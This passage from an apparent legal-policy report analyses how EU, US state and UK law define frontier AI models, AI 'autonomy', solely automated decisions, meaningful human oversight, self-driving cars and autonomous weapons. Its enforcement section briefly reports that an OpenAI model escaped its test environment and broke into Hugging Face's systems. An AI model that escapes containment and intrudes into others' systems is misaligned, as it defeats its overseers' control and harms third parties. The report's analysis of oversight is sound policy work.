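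This definition has the same drawback as a relative compute threshold, because a model can fall out of it when a competitor builds a better one. If a company trains a model in 2027 that is exactly as capable as one of the leading models of 2025, it can argue in its notification that the model is no longer among the most advanced. That argument may well succeed, even though the new model has all the capabilities that put the 2025 model in the systemic-risk class.

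Article 52 allows a provider to contest the presumption "with its notification", and allows a later reassessment only for models that the Commission has designated. If the older model's provider notified in 2025 without objecting, it has no express procedure for removing the model from the systemic-risk category. It could argue that the model dropped out automatically because the definition no longer describes it, but the presumption based on compute still applies. Providers of two equally dangerous models may therefore have different duties because they notified the Commission at different times.

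The Commission's 2024 answers suggest that a moving benchmark is justified because society may adapt to increasingly advanced models. This is plausible for cyberattacks, since once better models are widely available, defenders can use them to find and fix flaws that attackers would have exploited with an older model. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because instructions for growing a pathogen don't become less useful when a more capable model appears. A fixed test would suit that danger better.

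The benchmark and the compute threshold also diverge over time, because a model has to be better to count as one of the most advanced while 10²⁵ operations become cheaper. Kumar and Manning, who forecast the number of models above the American threshold, expected between 103 and 306 models to exceed the European one by the end of 2028. Three hundred models are unlikely to all be among the most advanced, so rebuttals that the Act calls exceptional would become routine unless the Commission uses its power to change the threshold or interprets "most advanced" very broadly.

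It is also uncertain which models set the benchmark. The Commission includes any model "amongst" the most advanced, although "match or exceed" could be read literally to cover only models level with the very best. If a laboratory keeps its strongest model for internal research, that model arguably isn't general-purpose under Article 3(63), so it shouldn't raise the benchmark for other models.

### The first months of enforcement

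The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Providers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The Commission's consolidated text of July 27, 2026 still sets the presumption at 10²⁵ and shows no amendment to Article 51.

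On August 24, 2026, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions, so the Office evidently had a working view of which providers those were. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it current, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

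It became unclear almost immediately what counts as one "model". In August, researchers checking whether providers had published the required training data summaries could not tell whether two OpenAI models, Luna and Sol, needed one summary or two. If Luna was the base for Sol, one might be enough. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, the AI Accountability Lab said it would treat such cases as separate models in future. The Commission's rule that later work on a model counts as part of the same model stops developers from restarting the compute count, but it also lets them document two different products as one.

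A larger gap became clear that summer, when an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, argues that the research exclusion in Article 3(63) may leave such unreleased models outside the duties. The guidelines narrow the gap somewhat by counting a model as on the market if its developer uses it internally for work that is essential to a product or service for others. A model that writes the code for a company's public chatbot might qualify, but one that only runs experiments probably wouldn't.

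*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of their incidents. It also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complained that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify those declarations, including compute figures.

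Martino Lena (2026) goes further in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, arguing that the Office has little power over the definitions it enforces because providers' own criteria still partly determine what "frontier" means. This seems overstated for the legal class, since the Commission decides every contested case. But the Commission relies largely on providers' own estimates and test results, and it may never hear of a model like Birch unless someone outside the company notices how good the model is.

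## "Autonomy" and "automated decision" in AI and data law

Most of the EU's AI Act regulates "AI systems" rather than general-purpose models. Article 3(1) defines an AI system partly as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The EU took that phrase from the OECD, and California's SB 53 uses very similar wording. None of the three texts specifies how much autonomy a system must have to meet the definition.

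### A requirement that almost everything meets

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system*, published in February 2025 and formally adopted that July, require an AI system to have only "some degree of independence" from human involvement. They exclude systems designed to work entirely by manual control. Software that works out a result from data a person typed in is independent enough, because nobody specified the result exactly.

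A pocket calculator meets this requirement because when someone enters 37 × 48, it produces 1,776, which the user did not enter. An electric typewriter does not meet it, because it prints only the letters that the typist chooses.

The calculator instead falls outside the Act because an AI system must also "infer" how to generate its outputs. The Commission says this requirement excludes basic data processing, chess programs that search through moves using hand-written rules, and software that predicts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. All of these produce results on their own, so they would meet the autonomy requirement. The guidelines call autonomy a necessary condition, but it is hard to think of software that infers how to generate its outputs and lacks autonomy.

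The federal FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, suggests that the word "autonomy" adds little to a legal definition of AI. The bill borrows its definition from a 2020 statute that doesn't mention autonomy but covers much the same systems as definitions that do.

This causes limited problems in the EU. According to the guidelines, the vast majority of AI systems are subject to no requirements under the Act, because the requirements depend mainly on what a system is used for, such as hiring or credit. The degree of autonomy matters later, when a provider decides how people should supervise the system.

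The shared wording is also weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because the drafters largely drew on one another's work. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and screened 896 academic records. They traced most official definitions to the OECD, which had adapted its framework from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The US standards agency NIST credited the OECD in 2023. The OECD then revised its definition with the EU's draft in mind, and the final AI Act moved closer to that revision.

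The OECD meant that different systems have different levels of autonomy. SB 53 changed the phrase slightly. In the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, it describes a system "that varies in its level of autonomy", which could mean a single system whose autonomy goes up and down. A court would probably ignore the difference.

A more serious problem is how to treat the people who work with these systems. Sun and colleagues note that, under a strict reading of the OECD's 2019 framework, software that calculates a credit score is not a complete AI system, because a bank employee acts on the score. The OECD's diagram allowed that employee to count as part of the system. Later texts tend to describe such systems as having a low level of autonomy. That may be enough to define AI, but a person refused a loan needs to know whether the software or the employee made the decision.

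### "Solely" automated decisions in Europe

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Even then, a person can usually ask for human intervention and contest the result.

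The word "solely" in Article 22 gives companies a reason to add a human reviewer who changes nothing. European data protection authorities said in their 2018 *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making* that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". They said a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

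The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning in April 2023 to drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court was not persuaded that their involvement was much more than symbolic.

The EU Court of Justice's *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023 concerned a different arrangement, in which SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a lender a score for a woman and the lender then refused her loan application. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it gave her only a general explanation and argued that the lender had made the decision.

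The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The Court was also worried that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

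After *SCHUFA*, a credit agency can't escape Article 22 just because a clerk at the bank signs the refusal. But the Court set no numerical threshold for when a lender "draws strongly" on a score. A lender that rejects everyone with a score below 600 clearly does, while one that treats the score as one of ten considerations may not. The ruling is also harder to apply to a bank that calculates its own scores, because no outside agency is involved and the bank has all the information. The parties would then probably argue again about whether the clerk's review was genuine.

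In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had used her data. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might help.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending Article 22, in a separate proposal from the one that changed the AI Act. The amendment would turn the right into a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. It would also make clear that a company can rely on the exception for contracts even when a person could have made the decision. The proposal keeps the word "solely", so Article 22 would still cover only solely automated decisions.

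Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, British law now treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Ministers may specify in regulations which cases meet that description. The Act puts the European authorities' warning about token reviewers into statute, but leaves "meaningful" undefined.

### New York's hiring tools

In 2021, New York City passed a narrower law, Local Law 144, which covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring and promotion. Employers must have an independent auditor test a covered tool for race and sex bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

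The city's consumer and worker protection department turned the phrase into something close to a rule. A tool is covered in three situations:

- the employer relies on its output alone;
- the output counts for more than any other criterion;
- the employer uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

If an employer gives a tool's score 40 per cent of the weight and gives experience, education and a written answer 20 per cent each, the tool is covered. It is no longer covered if all four criteria get 25 per cent, because the score then counts for no more than any other criterion. The score may still determine who gets the job, since most applicants could look much the same on the other three.

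In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers for the documents that the law requires. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5 per cent, and notices to candidates from 13.

The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may have used no such tool, others may have used one but given it too little weight to be covered, and some may have ignored the law. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered and doesn't have to publish its reasons. The researchers call this "null compliance".

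The published audits may also be unrepresentative. Nearly all reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often, and American regulators commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had a reason to conclude that the law didn't apply to them.

The New York State Comptroller's audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), found that the city had done little to check compliance. The department had received two complaints in the law's first two years, and three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The auditors called these cases "potential"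 because a missing audit proves a violation only if the law covers the tool.

A city could fix much of this by requiring employers to say which tools they use and why they believe a tool falls outside the law. An inspector could then find false reasons. Similarly, the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a provider that considers its hiring system too minor to count as high-risk to record its reasons and register the system.

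### Colorado and California

Colorado moved away from asking whether a human takes part. Its 2024 AI law, which never took effect, covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in important decisions, as Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* notes. The governor signed a replacement in May 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says the new law applies from January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

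The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that "materially influences" decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and education. The technology's output must affect the outcome and be more than a "de minimis" (legally negligible) factor. The act excludes spreadsheets that need human analysis and don't use machine learning, which answers the objection that troubled New York's task force.

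The act also excludes tools that an individual uses solely to summarise or organise information for human review. A vendor could apparently avoid the act by replacing a score of 58 out of 100 with a paragraph that describes the applicant as experienced but weak on leadership. The state's draft rules address this by treating any "opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion" as an inference that can influence a decision. A summary that merely leaves out the applicant's best job would be harder to catch.

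The legislature let the attorney general clarify "materially influence", and the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two versions in August. Under the first, a factor is de minimis only if its impact is trifling, trivial or incidental. Under the second, a factor is de minimis if it is not a "substantial factor", a phrase the legislature had just removed.

Both versions contain a rebuttable presumption that a tool influenced a decision if the tool scored or ranked a person, the decision-maker looked at the result, and the decision agreed with it. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comment on Colorado ADMT* that agreement doesn't prove influence. That is true because a careful manager and a good tool will often choose the same candidate. But only the company has the records, so it seems fair to make it produce them.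 An interim draft in October kept a presumption, and Crenshaw (2026) again asked the state to narrow it in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*.

California's new data protection rules take effect on the same day but, by contrast, apply only if a tool makes a significant decision without "human involvement" (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A reviewer counts as involved if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

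A California company can therefore take its tool outside the rules by assigning a suitable reviewer. The law firm ZwillGen sees no blanket exclusion for reviewed decisions in Colorado, though it thinks independent review of every output might still show that a tool had no material influence. In one example in the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), two people review a promotion after the software has recommended against it, and the employer must still tell the employee what part the software played.

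Colorado uses human review mainly as a remedy. After an unfavourable decision, the person affected can ask for "meaningful human review", which the company must provide as far as is commercially reasonable. That qualification may matter, because a company that makes thousands of decisions a day can argue that reviewing each one properly would cost too much.

### "No meaningful human oversight"

The laws on frontier models use similar words for a different purpose. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that commits a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same phrase, and neither text defines it.

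In these laws, the phrase separates a model acting by itself from a criminal using a model as a tool. If a gang uses a model to shut down a hospital network and causes $2 billion of damage, but its members choose each target and check each step, the attack has meaningful human supervision and falls outside this part of SB 53. Closer supervision makes that exclusion clearer. Another part of the definition covers expert help with weapons, but only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. The federal bill adds "cyber" weapons, which probably closes the gap.

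A human who approves commands without reading them raises the opposite problem, because the developer could argue that someone was supervising. A regulator could answer that the supervision was not "meaningful", but that word does not specify how much attention the person had to pay.

### Three hundred approvals a day

Suppose a company uses machine-learning software to score job applicants and recommend whether to interview them. An employee handles 300 recommendations in a working day of seven and a half hours, or one every 90 seconds. She approves 297 and changes three.

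The table compares two ways she might work. In the first, she sees only the score and the recommendation. In the second, she reads the application and records her own view before seeing the software's recommendation, and the score has no more weight than any other criterion. The results are the same both ways.

| Text | Sees only the score | Records her own view first |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, "AI system" | Covered | Covered |
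| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably covered | Probably not covered |
| Local Law 144 | Covered | Not covered |
| California data rules | Covered | Not covered |
| Colorado, first August version | Presumed covered for 297 decisions | Company can rebut the presumption |
| Frontier laws, if she were approving an AI agent's actions | Probably no meaningful oversight | Probably meaningful oversight |

Most reviewers work somewhere in between. Suppose a reviewer has the application open beside the recommendation and glances at it. Whether Local Law 144 covers the tool would depend largely on how the employer weights the criteria. If each of four criteria counted for 25 per cent, the tool would fall outside the law, however brief her review. Under California's rules, the answer would depend on whether a glance counts as analysis.

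Colorado's two versions could lead to different answers. Under the first, the company would have trouble showing that her judgement was independent, because she formed no view before seeing the output. Under the second, it could point to her expertise, her authority and the other information in front of her. It would still have to show that she had really reviewed that information, but not that she had recorded a judgement beforehand.

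The three decisions she changed show that she has the authority to disagree, but not that she paid attention to the other 297. Colorado's presumption would not apply to the three she changed.

### What would count as evidence

In practice, human review is sometimes nominal. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said that the process sped up payment of routine claims. In Poland, employment offices used software to sort unemployed people into categories that determined what help they could get. Jędrzej Niklas reported for the research group AlgorithmWatch in 2019 that clerks could change the category but did so in fewer than 1% of cases. The clerks lacked time, and some feared that their supervisors would question a change.

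In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, and that a human reviewer can make a flawed tool look acceptable. He would require agencies to show that oversight works before they adopt a tool. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency, though the same rule would be expensive for a small employer.

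In broad terms, the European, Californian and Colorado texts all require a human reviewer to have authority, competence and access to the underlying evidence. Colorado's text also requires that the reviewer not "default to the system output". A company can prove authority and training with a job description and a certificate, but these are also the easiest evidence to produce for a reviewer who does nothing. The time the reviewer had and the independence of her judgement are better evidence that she actually reviewed the decision.

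Checking whether reviewers had enough time requires only arithmetic. If reading an application properly takes four minutes, 300 of them take 20 hours, so the company would need about three reviewers to finish them in a working day. An inspector could compare staff rotas with the number of decisions, and software usually records how long each file was open. Short times are stronger evidence of a cursory review than long times are of a careful one, because a file can stay open while the reviewer does something else.

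The rate at which reviewers change recommendations is harder to interpret. If the software is wrong in three of 300 cases, an employee who changes only those three recommendations has done her job perfectly. If it is wrong in 30, an employee who changes three has missed at least 27 errors. A regulator who set a minimum rate would encourage companies to change decisions at random to meet it.

A better test would measure how much the recommendation changes the reviewer's decisions. The company could have her judge a random sample of 200 applications before she sees the software's recommendations. Suppose her decisions match the software's on 160 of them (80 per cent), but on 99 per cent of ordinary files, where she sees the recommendation first. The 19-percentage-point gap is a rough estimate of the software's influence. If her decisions matched on 98 per cent of the sample, the Chamber of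 Commerce's objection would have some force, since she would have made nearly all of the same decisions without the software.

The company could also add fictitious applications with plainly wrong recommendations to her daily work. A reviewer who catches 34 out of 40 is clearly reading them, while one who catches four is not. She shouldn't know which applications are fictitious, or she will be careful only with those. None of these laws requires such tests, but under Colorado's first August version, a judgement recorded before the reviewer saw the output would count as evidence against the presumption.

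## "Self-driving" in road traffic law

Road traffic law also has to decide whether a person is really supervising a machine, and it has dealt with degrees of autonomy for longer than most fields. California passed its first statute on autonomous vehicles in 2012. In 2014 SAE International, a professional body of automotive engineers, published a scale of driving automation from 0 to 5.

### Six levels

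Engineers usually call the scale J3016. Its current edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), sorts features by how they divide the work of driving between a person and the car. That work includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road, reacting to hazards and signalling, but not choosing where to go. A car can therefore reach the highest level without being autonomous in the philosophical sense of choosing its own goals.

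| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over if something goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Person | Emergency braking only |
| 1 | Person and system share | Person | Person | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | System | Person | Person | Cruise control combined with lane centring |
| 3 | System | System | Person, when the system asks | Software that drives in motorway traffic jams |
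| 4 | System | System | System | Driverless taxi limited to one city |
| 5 | System | System | System | Car that can drive itself wherever a person could |

The most important legal boundary is between levels 2 and 3. A level 2 car may steer and brake for an hour without help, but a person must watch the road throughout. At level 3 that person can look away, but must be ready to take over if the car asks or if something obviously fails, such as a tyre bursting. A level 4 car can bring itself to a safe stop if nobody responds. The line between levels 3 and 4 caused enough trouble that the 2021 edition had to clarify it, according to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021).

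J3016 is a "Recommended Practice" and imposes no requirements, but one of its stated purposes is to help lawmakers decide what their laws should cover. Regulators soon used it that way. ANSI (2018), the American standards institute, notes that the US Department of Transportation called vehicles at levels 3 to 5 "highly automated vehicles". In California, the levels now help determine who needs a permit.

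### California's definition and the cars it misses

The California Vehicle Code's *Section 38750* (2019) defined an autonomous vehicle as one with technology that could drive "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator". The version the California Legislature passed in 2024 also requires the technology to meet level 3, 4 or 5 of J3016, "as may be revised". Both versions exclude driver-assistance systems that cannot drive without a person's control or monitoring.

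In December 2016, under the earlier wording, Uber put self-driving Volvos on the streets of San Francisco without a permit, arguing that the cars needed a person watching at all times and so were not autonomous. A week later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) revoked the registrations of sixteen cars, and Uber moved its tests to Arizona. The DMV's current testing rules, in its *Order to Adopt*, rule out that argument because having someone in the car to monitor it and take over does not change its status as a test vehicle.

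A manufacturer with a level 3 system must get a testing permit, drive at least 50,000 test miles in autonomous mode and submit a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe. After it gets a permit to sell the cars, it must report collisions, system failures and miles driven. Mercedes-Benz received the first such permit for a level 3 system in 2023, for use on certain motorways at up to 40 miles an hour.

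A manufacturer with a level 2 system has none of these duties, even if its cars steer themselves through the same traffic. Federal rules require reports of some level 2 crashes, but California's DMV doesn't review the system before customers use it. Tesla benefited from this gap. In letters to the DMV in late 2020, its lawyers described its city-driving software, which customers knew as "Full Self-Driving", as level 2.

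California's DMV widened its definition of an autonomous vehicle in regulations adopted in April 2026, which also opened the state's roads to heavy driverless trucks, according to Insurance Journal's *California Adopts Rules Allowing Testing And Deployment of Heavy-Duty AVs* (2026). The definition now covers any vehicle "capable or designed with the goal of" operating at level 3 or above. The DMV may rely on any relevant information to decide whether a vehicle qualifies. It added manufacturers' demonstrations, other regulators' reports and media sources as examples to make this clearer, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*.

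A chief executive's promise on television that a car will soon drive itself could therefore become evidence of the car's design goal. But the same definition also requires the car to be capable of operating without a person's control or monitoring, and the statute still excludes systems that aren't. A regulation can't override a statute, so a system that needs supervision is probably still excluded, even if its maker hopes to sell one that doesn't later.

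The two texts could also diverge, because the statute follows future revisions of J3016 while the DMV's final regulations refer only to the April 2021 edition. ISO, the international standards body, has already marked the matching standard, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), for revision. If a revision of J3016 changes the boundary between levels 2 and 3, the statute's definition will change but the DMV's will not.

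### The case against Tesla

The DMV accused Tesla of falsely advertising its cars as autonomous vehicles. From May 2021, Tesla's website used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". It also described a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV alleged that the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles then and still could not. The cars needed human supervision, which kept Tesla out of the permit system and was also the basis for the DMV's claim that its advertising was misleading.

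Tesla replied that the DMV had known about "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" since 2016, and had let it use the names for years. It also claimed a constitutional right to free speech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023).

An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025 and ruled against Tesla that November. The judge called the name "Autopilot" part of "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity" to mislead consumers, as quoted in Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026).

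The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars in California for 30 days. In December the DMV accepted the findings on both names but reduced the penalty (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with "Autopilot" before the sales suspension would begin. Tesla had already renamed the other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

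On February 17, 2026, the California DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in the state and would avoid the suspension (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). Within days Tesla sued to reverse the ruling, arguing that the DMV had "baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser, according to Engadget's *Tesla sues California DMV after it banned the term 'Autopilot'*.

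In a separate lawsuit, a federal appeals court threw out an order in October 2026 that had let Californian customers sue as a class over Tesla's self-driving claims, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The drivers then asked the full court to take up the question, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

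Tesla had used the name "Autopilot" for eleven years before the DMV ruled on it. The company complied by changing its marketing, while the cars kept the same software and legal class. A false-advertising case can correct what buyers believe about a level 2 system, but it doesn't require anyone to check the system before sale.

Two other California provisions make such cases easier to bring. Vehicle Code section 24011.5, added by a 2022 bill, bars manufacturers from naming or marketing partial automation in language that would lead a reasonable person to think the car is autonomous. The DMV's 2026 rules treat such language as an advertisement that the car is autonomous if the manufacturer should have known its likely effect. Both provisions are standards, so a manufacturer that tries a new name can still argue about what a reasonable person would believe.

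### Britain's self-driving test

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets a two-part "self-driving test" in section 1 and does not use the SAE levels. The maker must have designed or adapted the vehicle intending one of its features to let it travel autonomously, and the vehicle must be able to do so "safely and legally" using that feature.

A vehicle travels "autonomously" if its equipment, rather than a person, controls it, and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. The second condition draws much the same distinction as the line between levels 2 and 3. It also covers monitoring by people outside the car. If a worker in a control room watches one taxi's cameras, ready to brake, the taxi isn't travelling autonomously. A worker who gives advice only when the taxi requests it probably doesn't affect its status. The answer is less clear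 if one worker watches ten taxis at once, because she might notice a danger too late for her intervention to count as "immediate".

"Safely" is a general standard too. The transport secretary must issue a statement of safety principles to guide how it is applied. The law firm SHMA explains in *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* that the principles must aim for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers".

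The transport secretary decides in advance whether to authorise a vehicle, so drivers and police officers don't have to decide for themselves whether it counts as self-driving. The authorisation identifies the self-driving feature, where and when it may operate, and whether it needs a "user-in-charge", a person in the car who can take control but isn't driving. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for how the vehicle drives.

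The Act regulates marketing through both a rule and a standard. Under the rule, ministers can reserve particular words and symbols for authorised vehicles, and a business that used a reserved word for any other car would commit an offence. The standard creates a separate offence for communications likely to confuse drivers about whether a car can drive itself safely and legally. If "self-driving" were reserved, a prosecutor would need only an advertisement and the register of authorised vehicles, without evidence of what customers understood.

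Most of this is not yet in force. The UK Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024, but the official revised text marks the self-driving test and the authorisation scheme as "Prospective". The safety principles were still a draft in September 2026, when the industry association ITS UK replied to a government consultation (*Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles*, 2026). The government has aimed to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

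The UK government planned to open a separate permit scheme for driverless taxis and buses in spring 2026. Taxi services also need consent from the local licensing authority. The criteria for giving consent in London are a main subject of the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026).

### One motorway trip

Suppose a woman on a motorway turns on a feature that steers, controls speed and changes lanes, and starts reading a book. Twenty miles later the car exceeds the speed limit, and after another twenty it brakes too late and hits the car in front. The table shows how the law would treat this trip, depending on the feature's status. The last column assumes the whole British Act is in force. Until it is, every private car in Britain belongs in the second-to-last column.

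| | California, level 2 | California, level 3 with permit | Britain, not authorised | Britain, authorised with a user-in-charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | She is failing to supervise | Fits her role if she can still respond | She is probably driving carelessly | Fits her role if she can still respond |
| Speeding | Her offence | Police can send the maker a notice; her own position is less clear | Her offence | Not her offence; the regulator can penalise the company |
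| Collision | Claim mainly against her | Claim against her, the maker or both | Claim against her, which her insurer pays | Insurer pays the victim and can recover from the company |
| Ignoring a request to take over | The car relies on her throughout | She may share the blame | The car relies on her throughout | She loses her immunity once the time allowed runs out |

British and Californian law differ most over a car that has official approval. Section 47 of the British Act provides that a user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle drives, with some exceptions. California has no equivalent. Its Vehicle Code calls the person in the driver's seat the "operator" of an autonomous vehicle, even while the software is driving, but the DMV's regulations use "driver" only for someone in control when the car is not in autonomous mode.

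Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when an autonomous vehicle breaks a traffic law. The manufacturer must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The notice starts an inquiry but carries no fine of its own. It does not settle whether someone reading a book in the vehicle could get an ordinary speeding ticket.

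If the car is level 2 or unauthorised, the answer is clear and nearly the same in both places. She was driving, which may surprise someone who bought a product called "Full Self-Driving".

### Why this definition is easier to use

Lawyers can apply "autonomous" to cars more easily than to hiring software or language models, partly because driving is a single task with a known list of parts. An engineer can establish whether the car or the person is supposed to do each part. "Intelligence" has no such list and no agreed endpoint.

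A machine can also record when control passes between the car and the person. California requires autonomous vehicles to keep sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, so an investigator can usually tell whether the software was driving. An employer's records rarely show as clearly whether a manager or a hiring tool made a decision.

Recording handovers doesn't show how good a system is, though. California used to make companies report every "disengagement", meaning every time a test car left autonomous mode. The DMV dropped this requirement in 2026 because the reports mixed dangerous failures with routine and precautionary takeovers. Companies now report only the times a person took over because the system had failed. A data recorder also can't establish whether a level 3 user was ready to respond before the car's takeover alert.

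Finally, a regulator can decide whether a car counts as self-driving before anyone relies on that classification. The owner, the insurer and the police then work from the same answer, and the burden of reaching it falls on a manufacturer with engineers and test data. Kaplow's analysis favours settling the law's content in advance in cases like this, because millions of trips will raise the same question.

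Classifying a car as autonomous doesn't show that it is safe. A level 4 taxi may drive worse than a well-supervised level 2 car, and California's test mileage is weak evidence of safety. The United States has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so 50,000 miles without a death would be unremarkable even for a system many times more dangerous than a human driver. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from the safety case.

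### Classification by the maker's intent

Under J3016, manufacturers assign a level to a feature according to what they designed it to do, because no set of tests could conclusively establish the level. A car that has driven 1,000 miles without help may still fail to detect a stationary lorry in the next mile, and only the manufacturer knows whether it designed the system to handle that or left it to the driver. A level 4 prototype stays at level 4 even while a safety driver supervises it, because the level depends on what the system is designed to do.

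But this means two cars with identical hardware and software can belong to different levels because their makers gave drivers different instructions. A company that wants to avoid permits and reports can call its system level 2, tell customers to keep watching the road, and leave them to bear the consequences if they don't. It doesn't have to change the car, so it gives up no performance, unlike an AI developer that stops training early to stay below a compute threshold.

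Britain's test requires capability as well as intent, so a maker can't earn self-driving status for a car just by claiming that it drives itself. The test does little to stop makers from understating what their cars can do. If a maker always expects a person to monitor the car, it doesn't intend the car to travel autonomously, and the car fails the intent requirement however well it drives. Britain does give manufacturers a stronger reason to seek the status than California does, since an authorised car would protect its user from prosecution and its maker could use the reserved words in advertising. In California, a maker gains less from moving up to level 3, and has to get permits, file reports and accept more of the blame.

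Regulators could also look at how people use a system. Many level 2 cars have a camera that checks whether the driver is watching the road. If camera data showed drivers looking away for more than ten seconds at a time on a third of their trips, the maker's claim that a person supervises the car would be false for much of its use, even if the manual told drivers to watch the road. A regulator could require stricter monitoring of drivers, or make the company meet the level 3 requirements until drivers looked away less often.

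## "Autonomous weapon" in military policy and arms talks

A carmaker can keep a car out of the autonomous class by telling drivers to watch the road. Governments can keep weapons out of the autonomous class in a similar way, and they also write the definitions. No international forum has agreed on a definition of "lethal autonomous weapon system", according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Existing definitions differ most in what they exclude.

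### Four definitions

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, covers any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", including weapons that an operator watches and can stop. The 2012 version referred to a "human operator", and Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the new version omits "human". The change makes no difference, because the directive defines an operator as a person.

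The directive allows these weapons, but three senior officials must approve most of them before formal development and again before use. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that no American rule requires a human to be "in the loop", though officials and commentators often cite one. The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons.

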